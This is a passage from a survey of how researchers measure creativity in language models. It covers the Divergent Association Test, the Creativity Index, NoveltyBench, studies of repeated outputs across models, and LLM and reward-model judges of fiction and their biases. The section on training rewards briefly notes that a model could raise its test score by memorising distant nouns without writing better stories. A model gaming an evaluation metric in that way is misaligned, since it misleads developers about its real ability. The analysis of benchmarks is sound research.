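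This limit does not explain why the DAT's specificity on the Arena was only 0.39. At a validity of 0.49, the formula allows a specificity of almost exactly 1, which would mean that the test measured everything in the ratings that the exam misses, and nothing else. On this benchmark, no test can have both the high validity a developer needs to predict Arena ratings and the high specificity a researcher needs to isolate creativity.

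### Why a test that random words can beat may still rank models

Schapiro and colleagues wrote a simple program that can't write a story but does even better on the DAT than random nouns. It starts with a random noun from a list of about 42,000 and repeatedly adds the noun with the lowest average cosine similarity to those already chosen. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 81.1 for the models and 78.4 for people. The scores for the program and the models average three embeddings, so they are on the same scale. The human score uses GloVe alone, so the comparison with people is rough.

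This seems to conflict with the finding that the DAT predicts creative writing. The difference in embeddings doesn't seem to explain the conflict, because the DAT still correlated with EQ-Bench ratings at 0.67 when Schapiro and colleagues used sentence embeddings, the kind under which Nakajima's random nouns scored so well.

The two results are compatible because a correlation across models depends only on how the models differ from one another, and neither the random lists nor the greedy program is among the models. Similarly, a spell checker would get full marks on a spelling test without being able to write an essay, but pupils who spell well may still tend to write better essays. Among language models, something that raises DAT scores, perhaps a wide vocabulary or a good grasp of how words are related, also seems to go with better ratings for writing.

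A developer can therefore use the DAT as a quick, rough way to rank models similar to the 55 in the study. The score doesn't support the claim that a model is more creative than people, because a model may reach 85 in a different way from a person. It would also be a poor training reward, because a model could raise its score by memorising a list of distant nouns or learning something like the greedy program, and neither should improve its stories. Adjusting a model's weights directly may work better. Schapiro and colleagues cite earlier work in which amplifying the weights that mattered most for divergent thinking raised both a model's DAT scores and people's ratings of its creativity on longer tasks.

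### The same words every time

No test significantly predicted output diversity, even though the DAT requires words that differ from each other. The DAT scores each list separately, so a model that gives the same good list 40 times gets the same average as one that gives 40 different but equally good lists. Schapiro and colleagues distinguish point creativity, the ability to produce one response that connects distant ideas, from distributional creativity, the ability to keep producing different responses. They suggest that current models can be good at one without being good at the other.

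The correlations alone only weakly support this. With 25 to 27 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be significant, so the DAT's correlation of 0.30 with Hivemind is not significant but could still reflect a real, modest relationship. The diversity benchmarks also cover only models from about spring 2025 or earlier.

The lists themselves are more convincing evidence. GPT-5.4 had the highest DAT score of the 55 models, and it included "quasar" in 39 of its 40 lists at a temperature of 1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked fifth and included "justice" in all 40. Raising the temperature to 2 hardly changed either count. Command R+, an older model from Cohere that ranked 14th, used its most common word, "galaxy", in only 7 of 40. Out of a possible 400 distinct words in forty lists of ten, Command R+ used 351 and GPT-5.4 used 98.

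Instruction tuning, which trains a text-completion model to act as an assistant, appears to be one cause. The researchers compared five small open models with their untuned base versions, which received the DAT as text to complete.

| Model | DAT, base | DAT, tuned | Distinct words, base | Distinct words, tuned | Most repeated word after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 | basket (40 of 40 lists) |
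| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 | fjord (19) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 | ocean (33) |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 | apple (40) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 | silence (35) |
| **Mean** | **77.4** | **81.4** | **296** | **97** | |

The number of distinct words fell in all five models, by about two-thirds on average. The rise in DAT scores is less certain, because Gemma accounts for most of it and Qwen's score fell. Without Gemma, the average gain is only 1.8 points. All five models have fewer than ten billion parameters, so the drop in distinct words may differ in size in larger models.

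The tuned Mistral model's average score is misleading because the model gave almost the same list every time. Over 120 attempts at three temperatures, its mean DAT score was 81.20 with a standard error of 0.01, by far the smallest of any model in the study. Because of this repetition, the small error isn't a sign of a precise measurement of ability, as it normally would be.

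## Counting novelty and variety in generated text

Word tests don't predict how varied a model's answers are, so researchers also measure the outputs directly. They check how much of a text already exists elsewhere, how much an answer repeats itself, and how closely a model's answers to the same prompt resemble one another. A model that writes the same strange poem every time would do well on overlap with existing text but badly on similarity between answers.

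### Novelty against existing text

*AI as Humanity's Salieri* (Lu, Sclar and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Creativity Index, which estimates how much of a text someone could rebuild from passages on the web. The method searches a reference corpus for runs of consecutive words from the text. For a minimum run length L, a word counts as unique if no matching run of L or more words contains it. The share of unique words is the text's L-uniqueness, and the index adds up this share over a range of values of L. Averaging the shares instead gives the same comparisons on a scale from 0 to 1.

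This invented example uses L = 3 and L = 4. Suppose the corpus contains all of the first sentence, only "the old clock" from the second, and no three-word run from the third.

| Text | L = 3 | L = 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old clock struck twelve | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The old clock coughed up seven herons | 0.57 | 1 | 0.79 |
| Herons the seven coughed clock up old | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The third line has the same words as the second in random order, and it gets the highest possible score. The formula has no term for grammar or sense, so the only safeguard against rewarding nonsense is the choice of texts. Lu and colleagues compared published human writing with fluent model output.

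The study used a corpus of 900 million web documents and five models from the GPT-3 and ChatGPT period. Each model continued an opening sentence from a human novel, poem or speech. When the program counted only exact matches, the professional writers and historical figures scored 66% higher than the models on average. The gap was 52% for novels, 31% for poems and 115% for speeches. When the program also counted close paraphrases, the gap for novels grew to 103%. Telling ChatGPT to "be bold and creative" did not significantly change its score.

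Lu and colleagues also compared three models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which tunes a model towards answers that people prefer. The index fell by 30.1% when only exact matches counted, but by 8.9% when paraphrases counted too. RLHF therefore seems to have made the models' wording more conventional, with a much smaller effect on their content.

The scores of human books differ by about as much as those of human and AI texts. *The Hunger Games* scored 35% higher than *Twilight*, slightly more than the gap between human and AI poems. Most of the human texts were well-known works, so the results don't show how the models compare with ordinary writers.

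The index depends heavily on the corpus. GPT-4's training data was about two years more recent than the web corpus and included private text, so phrases that GPT-4 had learned could look new. Lu and colleagues replaced the corpus with text by three newer open models, and human novels then scored 30% higher than GPT-4's. But GPT-4's prose would be expected to resemble AI writing more closely than human prose does, so this result shows that GPT-4 wrote like other models, not that it copied the web. Anyone who applies the index to a model from 2026 will have the same difficulty.

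### Variety within one answer

The simplest measure of repetition within a text is distinct-n, the number of different n-word runs divided by the total number of n-word runs. "Time is a river, time is a thief" has seven two-word runs, but "time is" and "is a" each occur twice, so its distinct-2 score is 5/7, or 0.71. Shuffled words also score well because they rarely repeat a pair, while a poem with a refrain scores badly.

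A text can also repeat its grammar while changing its words. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, looked for common sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner, noun, verb, determiner, adjective, noun. At least one of these templates appeared in 97% of film plots by language models and 77% of those by people. This method detects formulaic sentences, but such sentences can still express new ideas.

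### Variety across repeated answers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if a user who had seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer.

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts, 1,000 of them from real conversations with ChatGPT. Each model answers every prompt ten times at a temperature of 1. The researchers group the answers using a classifier they trained on 1,000 pairs of answers they had labelled themselves. The classifier compares each new answer with one from every existing group. The answer joins the first group that matches, or starts a new one if none does. The number of groups is the model's distinct score.

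The classifier agreed with human labels on 79% of 100 test pairs according to the paper's main text, but 71% according to its appendix, so individual counts are rough.

Ten different pieces of nonsense could still form ten groups, so a second score, called utility, includes quality. A reward model's score, converted to a scale from 1 to 10, gives each answer a quality u. Any answer that repeats an earlier group counts as zero. The formula also assumes that after each answer the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, so later answers matter less:

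utility = (1 − p) / (1 − p^k) × Σ p^(i−1) × newᵢ × uᵢ

Here p is 0.8, k is 10, and newᵢ is 1 if answer i starts a new group and 0 otherwise. If a model repeats one answer of quality 8 ten times, utility is 1.8. If the second answer is different but equally good, and the other eight are repeats, utility rises to 3.2. Ten different answers of quality 8 get the full 8, while ten different nonsense answers of quality 1 get 1. A perfect answer repeated ten times can't score above 2.24.

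The table shows six of the 20 models, which date from 2024 and early 2025.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.20 | 3.39 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |

The smallest Llama model gave the largest number of distinct answers but had low utility, which suggests many of its answers were poor. Gemma 2 2B had the highest utility of all 20 models. Within a family, larger models usually gave fewer distinct answers, though Llama 3.1 405B gave more than the smaller Llama 3.3 70B (2.49).

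Eight of the researchers also answered the 100 prompts they had written. Asked for the best car to buy in 2023, they named eight different cars, while GPT-4o recommended the Toyota RAV4 Hybrid in all five answers printed in the paper. Zhang and colleagues consider the variety among the eight a low estimate of human variety, because they all worked or studied at one institution. Their answers were still more varied than those of most of the models. But this compares eight people with one system. One person asked eight times would probably name the same car, and a user may want consistent answers when asking for such advice.

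GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.0 Pro roughly matched the human group in variety when the researchers kept all previous answers in the conversation and asked for a different one. A system prompt that asked for unique answers increased variety only slightly.

### The Artificial Hivemind and its baseline

NoveltyBench measures repetition within one model, but different models may also give the same answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests from real users. They embedded the answers and measured the cosine similarity of each pair. Within a single model, the average similarity was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between two models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

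Another test pooled all 1,250 answers to a request and picked out the 50 most similar to one another. On average, these came from about eight of the 25 models. The number would be one if each model had its own distinctive answers, and about 22 if the models were indistinguishable.

The similarity figures need a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of between 0.1 and 0.2 for random answers to different requests, but only as a guide to the scale. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) calculates a stricter baseline from answers by 43 of the original study's models. It uses pairs of answers that respond to the same prompt with different ideas, such as one metaphor comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was between 0.70 and 0.72, depending on how the researchers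 identified the ideas. Answering the same prompt therefore accounts for most of the distance between the random baseline and the 0.8 threshold.

Some repetition remains. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas had a similarity above 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs from the same prompt in the original study under a sampling method meant to increase variety. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for metaphors on twelve topics and found an average within-model similarity of 0.805, close to the original result.

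Embedding similarity reveals little about which ideas recur, so the researchers had a language model label what each answer compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the newer models' answers and 90.2% of the older models'. Jiang and colleagues had described two main clusters, rivers and weavers, but weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the older models' answers. The models clearly used one metaphor far more than any other, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might use it almost as often.

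Neither study compared the variety of the models' answers with that of human answers. Schaeffer and colleagues collected a small set of answers from crowd workers but discarded it because they suspected that language models had written most of it. Until someone collects answers that are reliably human, nobody can say whether the models' answers are less varied than people's.

The remedy is also uncertain. Jiang and colleagues suggest that training should play a part, and some methods add diversity to the reward. Schaeffer and colleagues show that prompts can also help. When they told models to act as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of labelable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which was not statistically significant.

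### Adding a test of quality

Several frameworks from 2026 combine these counts with a check on the quality of the answers. *CreativityPrism* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 17 measures from eight tasks into quality (whether an answer does its job), novelty (how far it departs from common answers) and diversity (how widely a model's answers range). In a coding task, for instance, quality means that the program works, and novelty means that it differs from known solutions.

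Nonsense that gets full marks for novelty and diversity but none for quality would score two-thirds if a developer averaged the three scores, but zero if the developer multiplied them.

The study tested 17 models, from small open ones to models in the GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek families. The largest models led the open models that people can run themselves by about 15% in creative writing and logical reasoning, but had no significant advantage in divergent thinking.

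Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, use one method for problem-solving, research ideas and stories. At each step of a solution, the model proposes ten ways to continue. The program groups continuations that mean the same thing, adds up the probabilities in each group c, and calculates the semantic entropy:

H = −Σ P(c) log P(c)

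If ten equally likely continuations all mean the same thing, their semantic entropy (H) is 0. It is 0.69 if they split evenly between two meanings and 2.30 if all ten differ. In a test on 50 practical problems, three people chose which of two models had the wider range of ideas. Semantic entropy matched their majority choice more closely (kappa 0.56) than the older measures, cosine similarity (0.49) and distinct-2 (0.34).

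Ten unrelated strings of nonsense would also score 2.30, so a panel of language models separately judges whether the finished solution is feasible, coherent or otherwise fit for its task. But the finished solution contains only the most probable continuation from each step, so nonsense among the other nine raises the entropy without being judged.

In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) define creativity as novelty multiplied by quality. They propose to measure it by how well models perform in the "long tail", where prompts or answers are rare in a reference corpus. They measure rarity as the share of four-word runs that don't appear in the Pile, a large collection of training text from 2020. A prompt's novelty score combines the share for the prompt itself with the average share for all the models' answers to it. The proposed measure,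 q@Tail, is the average quality of a model's answers to the most novel prompts.

A model can't gain much in this ranking by writing nonsense, because its answers barely affect which prompts count as novel, and a reward model or an answer key would give nonsense low marks for quality. The drawback is that original answers earn no direct credit either, so a model could lead the ranking by answering unusual prompts in competent, familiar prose.

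Across 15 benchmarks and 26 open-weight models, creativity benchmarks contained rarer prompts or answers than standard ones. Model rankings based on the more novel prompts also matched users' votes on creative writing in Chatbot Arena more closely. But those votes closely follow general capability, so unusual prompts may be better at separating strong models from weak ones. Wang and colleagues tested methods for making models more creative, and most raised novelty without consistently improving quality in the tail.

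### Whether the measures agree

*Rethinking Creativity Evaluation* compares the Creativity Index, grammatical templates, an LLM judge and perplexity on the same texts. Perplexity is high when a language model predicts the words of a text poorly. Each of the three datasets has a creative and an uncreative group. They contrast film plots by people with plots by language models, unusual solutions to practical problems with conventional ones, and papers accepted by a machine learning conference with rejected ones.

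The table shows the chance that a random text from the creative group outscores one from the other group. These figures are calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations, assuming each group's scores follow a bell curve. A measure that couldn't tell the groups apart would be at 50%.

| Measure | Film plots | Practical problems | Research papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity Index | 99% | 53% | 50% |
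| Perplexity | 48% | 49% | 52% |
| LLM judge | 76% | 62% | 49% |

Templates were no more consistent. They were rarer in the human film plots but more common in the unusual solutions (39%) than in the conventional ones (32%).

The Creativity Index achieved a near-perfect result on film plots, but the "creative" plots are the human ones, so any measure that can recognise AI writing would do well. Lu and colleagues had already used the index to detect AI text, and it outperformed DetectGPT, a program built for that purpose. For the practical problems, the researchers rewrote both groups in a consistent style, and the index was then barely better than chance. The index also depends on its settings, and the gap between two groups can double when the range of L changes from 5–7 to 5–11.

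The near-chance results on research papers may partly reflect poor labels. When annotators picked the more creative text from random pairs, they agreed with the labels 73% of the time. Reviewers also reject papers for reasons other than a lack of originality, although the researchers matched the two groups on scores for soundness and presentation.

Hou and colleagues found a similar split across models. Quality and diversity scores tended to rise together across domains, but novelty scores often correlated weakly or negatively with the other measures. The researchers suggest that the tasks define novelty too differently for the scores to match.

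Whether larger models appear more creative also depends on the measure. Wang and colleagues point out that studies of novelty against web text find that it rises with model size, while studies of variety across answers find that it falls. Both findings can be right, since a larger model may write a less familiar answer and then repeat it more often.

*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* reports that scores on the MMLU-Pro exam had a much stronger negative correlation with diversity on the Hivemind prompts (−0.59) than with scores on NoveltyBench, the other diversity benchmark. One likely reason is that NoveltyBench also rewards quality, so capable models regain some of the points they lose for repetition.

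## Automatic judges of fiction compared with human readers

Developers also use language models to judge fiction, because counting repeated phrases doesn't show whether an unusual story is good or bad. To test a judge, researchers set aside pairs of texts that people have compared and count how often the judge picks the text people preferred. Guessing scores 50%, and because people disagree with each other, the highest possible score is below 100%.

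A prompted LLM judge is a general-purpose model prompted to pick the better of two texts. A scalar reward model, described in the first section, is trained on human choices and scores each text separately. A generative reward model is also trained on human choices, but it writes its judgment in words, and some write out their reasoning first.

### LitBench and Reddit's votes

LitBench, Fein and colleagues' collection of Reddit story pairs, has 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from 2023 onwards.

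The longer story had won in 65% of the pairs chosen by upvotes and posting times, so a program could have scored 65% by always picking the longer story. To remove this bias, the researchers dropped pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This filtering helped more than extra data. When they trained small reward models on much larger sets of up to 1.03 million pairs, accuracy levelled off at 65% without the rule on posting times and at 70% without the correction for length. The model trained without the length correction usually picked the longer story.

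| Judge | Training on LitBench | Agreement with votes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, scalar | yes | 78% |
| Best generative model, verdict only | yes | 78% |
| Generative model, reasons first | yes | 72% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, prompted | no | 73% |
| DeepSeek R1, prompted | no | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, prompted | no | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | no | 58% |

Training a judge helped more than using a larger model. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 58% when prompted and 78% after training, five points above the best prompted judge of early 2025. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tried several prompts on each family of models and kept the best. Some of those prompts asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, so even a prompted judge's score may partly reflect knowledge of Reddit.

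The forum's voters have recognisable tastes. When the researchers read 50 pairs, the winners often had a twist or a clever joke, and many losers felt dry or confusing. A simple model they trained on 32 story features predicted 61% of the votes. Stories tended to win if they had witty dialogue or referred to themselves as stories, and to lose if they had sustained first-person narration or long passages of world-building.

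Crowd-workers agreed with the scalar model on new stories only 56.4% of the time. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and people compared the model's top choice with its bottom one. This should have been an easy comparison, so agreement on an ordinary pair would probably be lower. Some of the drop from 78% is expected, because each label is one reader's choice rather than a pooled vote. The 2025 preprint of the LitBench paper gave slightly different figures (57% for the top story and 41% for the bottom) and reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance on this test.

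The paper presents this check as evidence that the reward model works on new material, but an appendix casts doubt on this. On five outside sets of writing comparisons, many of them between edited drafts of AI text, the model scored 47%, 48%, 50%, 54% and 67%. The 47% was on 144 comparisons based on the expert judgements in *Art or Artifice?*, so the model was no better than chance at predicting the experts' preferences, although it is fairly good at predicting Reddit users' favourites.

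### WritingPreferenceBench

LitBench's stories differ in many ways at once, including grammar and coherence. *Beyond Correctness* introduced WritingPreferenceBench to test judges on pairs without such obvious differences. It has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs in eight genres, from fiction and poetry to advertising copy. Twenty language models wrote the texts. An automatic filter removed about 15% of them for serious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest for creativity and style.

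Reward models can reach 95% accuracy on RewardBench, a test that covers safety, facts and following instructions. On the new pairs, four scalar reward models averaged 52.7% and 14 prompted judges averaged 53.9%. The paper's headline figure for reward models that write out their reasons is 81.8%.

That last figure is the English score of one model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 73.3% in Chinese. The three reasoning models averaged about 65% over both languages. The average for scalar models is also uncertain. Two of the four have identical English scores in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error, and one of those two, AceMath, was built for mathematics. The length matching is loose, since the lengths of the preferred English texts varied about three times as much as those of the rejected ones.

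Results differ widely between genres, which the averages don't show. The table compares the mean for the 14 prompted judges, calculated from the paper's individual scores, with the results for the best reasoning model.

| Genre | Prompted, English | Prompted, Chinese | RM-R1-Qwen2.5, English | RM-R1-Qwen2.5, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiction | 53% | 66% | 90% | 86% |
| Promotional writing | 60% | 38% | 76% | 56% |
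| Poetry | 65% | 56% | 92% | 82% |
| Scripts | 32% | 62% | 86% | 73% |
| All eight genres | 55% | 52% | 82% | 73% |

Some of these swings are probably noise. The percentages for Chinese poetry and Chinese scripts are nearly all multiples of one-eleventh, so each genre seems to have only 11 pairs, and English scripts seem to have 23. AceMath's 18% on Chinese poetry, which the paper treats as a catastrophic failure, would be two correct answers out of 11.

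All 14 prompted judges scored below 50% on the more than 100 pairs of Chinese promotional writing. Random guessing wouldn't produce that, so the judges must have shared a bias that the annotators didn't have. It may have involved formatting. The annotators' guide assigned low marks to texts that follow a rigid template, such as a subheading on every paragraph, and language models often write that way. Across all Chinese pairs, OpenAI's o3 chose the annotators' preferred text only 42% of the time, so reversing its choices would have matched the annotators more often.

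The prompted judges did slightly worse on the Chinese pairs overall, even though the human scores for those pairs were further apart, which should have made them easier. But the judges did much better on Chinese fiction than on English fiction, so poor comprehension of Chinese doesn't fully explain the result.

### Whether written reasons help

Writing reasons lowered a trained judge's accuracy from 78% to 72% in LitBench, but the best judge in WritingPreferenceBench writes reasons. These results conflict less than they seem to, because only LitBench isolates the effect of the reasons. Fein and colleagues trained models on the same story pairs with and without reasons, while the models tested on WritingPreferenceBench also differ in their training data and base models. Another reasoning model the same size as the best judge, RM-R1-DeepSeek-Qwen-7B, scored only 57% in English and 50% in Chinese.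 Among the prompted judges, those with built-in reasoning did no better than the others.

The source of the reasons may also matter, because GPT-4.1 wrote the reasons that LitBench's models learned to imitate, and it matched the votes only 70% of the time. Larger models handled the added text better, and accuracy with reasons rose to 74% at best.

Another difference is how people produced the labels. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench scored each text against written criteria, and a judge that works through criteria before deciding follows a similar procedure. Reddit readers upvote stories without such a list. If this explanation is right, written reasons should help a judge predict rubric scores but do little to help it predict popular votes. Researchers could check by training one model on both kinds of label, with and without reasons, but neither study did.

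### Models as judges on the Torrance writing test

Having an expert evaluate a story with the Torrance Test of Creative Writing costs about $20, so Chakrabarty and colleagues tried to automate the test. They had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 1.3 answer its 14 yes-or-no questions about each of the 48 stories. For each question, the model listed relevant details, such as passages that appeal to the senses, before answering. The researchers then compared each model's answers with the majority vote of three experts.

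The average agreement, corrected for chance, was close to zero for all three models. GPT-4 got above 0.2 on only two of the 14 tests. Adding examples of expert answers to the prompt didn't help on the few tests where the researchers tried it.

Length may be part of the difficulty. Chakrabarty and colleagues note that GPT-4 had shown some ability to judge creative answers of under 100 words, while these stories averaged 1,400. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) reports a similar contrast from earlier work. On the Alternative Uses Task, Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, was 0.49 between models and people and 0.39 between people. On a complex multi-step task, the ordinary correlation between a model and people was 0.31. If scores follow a bell curve, a tau of 0.49 corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.70, so the drop between the two tasks is from about 0.70 to 0.31.

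Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Creativity Evaluation for Large Language Models*, improved the results by giving the judge a reference story. For each test, the judge reads an AI story beside the *New Yorker* story with the same plot and rates the AI story from −2 (significantly worse) to +2 (significantly better). It rates each pair twice, once in each order. The AI story passes the test if the two ratings add up to at least −2, meaning that on average the judge rated it no more than slightly worse than the original. The method then ranks the three AI stories written from each plot by how many tests they pass.

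With this method, Claude 3.5 ordered pairs of AI stories as the experts did 75% of the time, compared with 64% using the original prompts. GPT-4o rose from 64% to 72%. But the test had only 36 pairs, from three AI stories for each of 12 plots, so Claude's improvement amounts to four pairs. Li and colleagues also chose the passing mark by testing several values on the same stories, which tends to inflate the result. On a second set of 50 texts, GPT-4o scored 78% with or without the new method.

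Asking the judge to analyse the stories before rating them did help here. With the reference story present in both conditions, the analysis raised Claude's rank correlation with the experts from 0.42 to 0.49, and that of the open model Qwen2-72B from 0 to 0.22. This fits the idea that written reasons help when the human judges also used a rubric, but 12 plots are too few to establish it.

Another approach is to predict individual readers' judgments. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (2025) measures how much an expert's explanation changes a model's assessment of a story, and uses that change to build a judge for each reader.

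### Stories by newer models

*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi, 2026) tested a judge on stories by more recent models. Five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, each wrote 20 stories from Reddit prompts, and the researchers added 100 human stories from the same forum. A mixed group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 for creativity and ten related qualities. Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024, rated them on the same scales, with a separate request for each quality so that one rating wouldn't influence the next. The researchers withheld each story's authorship from both the people and the model.

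| Quality | People, human stories | People, AI stories | Llama, human stories | Llama, AI stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |

Readers saw little difference between the AI and human stories. Only their ratings of authenticity and elaboration differed significantly, and both favoured the AI stories. The Llama judge rated the AI stories higher on all 11 qualities. It also gave every AI story a 5 for creativity, so those scores could not rank the AI stories. On the human stories, its creativity ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with readers' ratings, which means that, ignoring ties, it put about 61% of pairs in the same order as readers did. The correlation for surprise was 0.01.

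Automatic measures did no better. The correlation between the Creativity Index and people's creativity ratings was 0.07. The highest correlation in the comparison was 0.29, between repetitive sentence structure and ratings of elaboration. Text with higher perplexity tended to get slightly lower ratings.

Even a good measure would show low correlations here, because each story had only about 2.2 human ratings. If two readers' ratings correlate at 0.12, as the students' haiku ratings did, a perfect measure would correlate with averages of so few ratings at about 0.48, so noise alone doesn't explain the correlation of 0.07.

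The preference for AI stories is harder to interpret. Tutone and colleagues call it self-preference, but none of the stories came from a Llama model. The judge may have been rewarding smooth prose, which is more common in AI stories. Also, 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. Many participants may therefore have read human stories in AI prose, which would make the two sets seem more alike to them than to the judge.

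Judges do much better in some other recent tests. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), a judge agreed with people on 89.9% of answers about 100 samples, and people agreed with one another on 91.6%. These are raw rates, so even a poor judge would score high if the right answer was the same for most samples. The judge did slightly worse than a person on quality questions and slightly better on diversity questions, where it had the advantage of being compared with the pooled human answer.

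*Narrative Theory-Driven LLM Methods for Automatic Story Generation and Understanding* describes an intermediate result from Sun and colleagues (2026), who tested three judges on 200 stories using criteria from the literary theorist Tzvetan Todorov. The judges showed fair to moderate agreement with people, and Gemini 3 Flash came closest. The survey also covers NovelCritique, an 8-billion-parameter model that Yang and Jin trained on readers' book reviews. It matched human ratings of book-length stories better than GPT-4o did, which supports LitBench's finding that suitable training data can matter more than model size.

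### EQ-Bench Creative Writing

EQ-Bench Creative Writing ranks models without new human judgements. According to the benchmark-tracking site CodeSOTA, each model in version 3 answers 32 prompts three times, producing 96 texts. The prompts ask for things that language models tend to do badly, such as humour, romance, keeping track of where characters are, and unusual narrators. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scores each text against a rubric and then compares texts by different models. The Glicko-2 rating system, originally designed for chess, turns the wins and losses into ratings and gives more weight to clear wins.

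The comparisons are meant to separate the best models. A judge that gives nearly every good story full marks, as Llama did in the study by Tutone and colleagues, can still choose between two of them. But the ratings are relative, so a model that ranks first could still write poor stories.

The benchmark tries to limit bias towards long texts, whichever text comes first, and wordy or incoherently poetic prose. Wombatech's *Exploring the Art of AI* describes two common remedies: cutting long outputs short and running each comparison in both orders. Both are mechanical and reliable, but incoherent poetic prose is a harder problem because the judge itself has to recognise it.

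EQ-Bench's *Emotional Intelligence Benchmark for LLMs* describes an earlier test that the project used to choose judges. Candidate judges scored writing by 19 models on 36 narrow criteria, and the project assessed them partly by how closely their scores followed Chatbot Arena ratings. This is a reasonable check against obvious failures, but Arena ratings largely follow general capability, so a judge could do well by recognising which texts came from stronger models.

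### How large the biases are

Soumik (2026) tested five judge models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta on general assistant tasks and found that style bias was the largest, at 0.76 to 0.92, while position bias was at most 0.04. Swapping the order of two texts therefore addresses the smaller problem. These sizes may differ for fiction, where style is also part of what a judge is supposed to assess.

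Length bias seems to depend on how a judge was made. When one answer was an expanded version of the other, all five of Soumik's judges tended to prefer the shorter one. They weren't just rewarding brevity, because they chose correctly in 92% to 100% of control pairs with truncated answers. The LitBench reward model that favoured longer stories had learned the preference from Reddit votes, and the bias went away when the researchers balanced the data.

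Ornate language may also influence judges of fiction. In the cue-word study by Ismayilzada and colleagues, the LLM judges favoured a varied vocabulary and rated AI stories 1.85 points above human ones on a five-point scale.

Judges may also favour text from their own family of models. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that judges in pairwise comparisons systematically favour certain outputs, including their own, and that different judges therefore produce different rankings. This bias is a concern for EQ-Bench, where a Claude model judges other Claude models. Using a judge from another company wouldn't remove a more general preference for AI prose.

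In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), 556 people and 13 AI models judged passages by the French writer Raymond Queneau and versions by GPT-4, with true labels, false labels or none. People were 13.7 percentage points more likely to prefer a passage when they believed a person had written it, and the models were 34.3 points more likely. An LLM judge can therefore favour AI writing when it doesn't know the source and mark the same writing down when it does. Hiding the author's name removes only the bias against labelled AI writing, and a developer who trains a model against the judge will reinforce whatever bias remains.

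### What popular votes leave open

A judge that matches popular votes has learned what a particular group of readers likes under particular conditions. LitBench's readers are Reddit users, who according to Fein and colleagues are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged. They read stories of about 550 words on average, often for fun. Their votes contain little information about whether a novel stays coherent over 300 pages or a story improves on a second reading.

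Another limit is that users of Arena-style sites often vote after a few seconds, according to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings and so has an interest in the argument. Confident prose makes a good impression in that time, but originality and restraint take longer to notice. Surge AI gives the example of a character who sits down in a diner booth and later falls out of a chair that was never there. A hurried voter misses the mistake, so such votes don't train a judge to catch it.

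People can also like a story they consider bad art. *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) took ten winning entries from a flash fiction competition and had GPT-4o write a new story from each one's premise. Readers who didn't know who wrote each story found the AI stories kitschier, even when they liked them better. The study used only ten pairs and a model from 2024, so the result may not hold for current models. But a vote records only which story a reader preferred, so an automatic judge could match every vote and still fail to identify the stories readers found kitschy.

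The most informative test pairs would be those where experts and ordinary readers prefer different stories. A judge can't agree with both groups on those pairs, so its choices would show which group's preferences it matches. LitBench has no expert votes and WritingPreferenceBench has no votes from ordinary readers, so neither can identify these pairs.

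## How image aesthetic scorers are built

There are two main kinds of image scorer. An aesthetic predictor scores a picture without using the prompt and learns from people's ratings. An image preference model also takes the prompt into account and learns from people's choices between pictures made for the same prompt.

### The LAION-Aesthetics predictor

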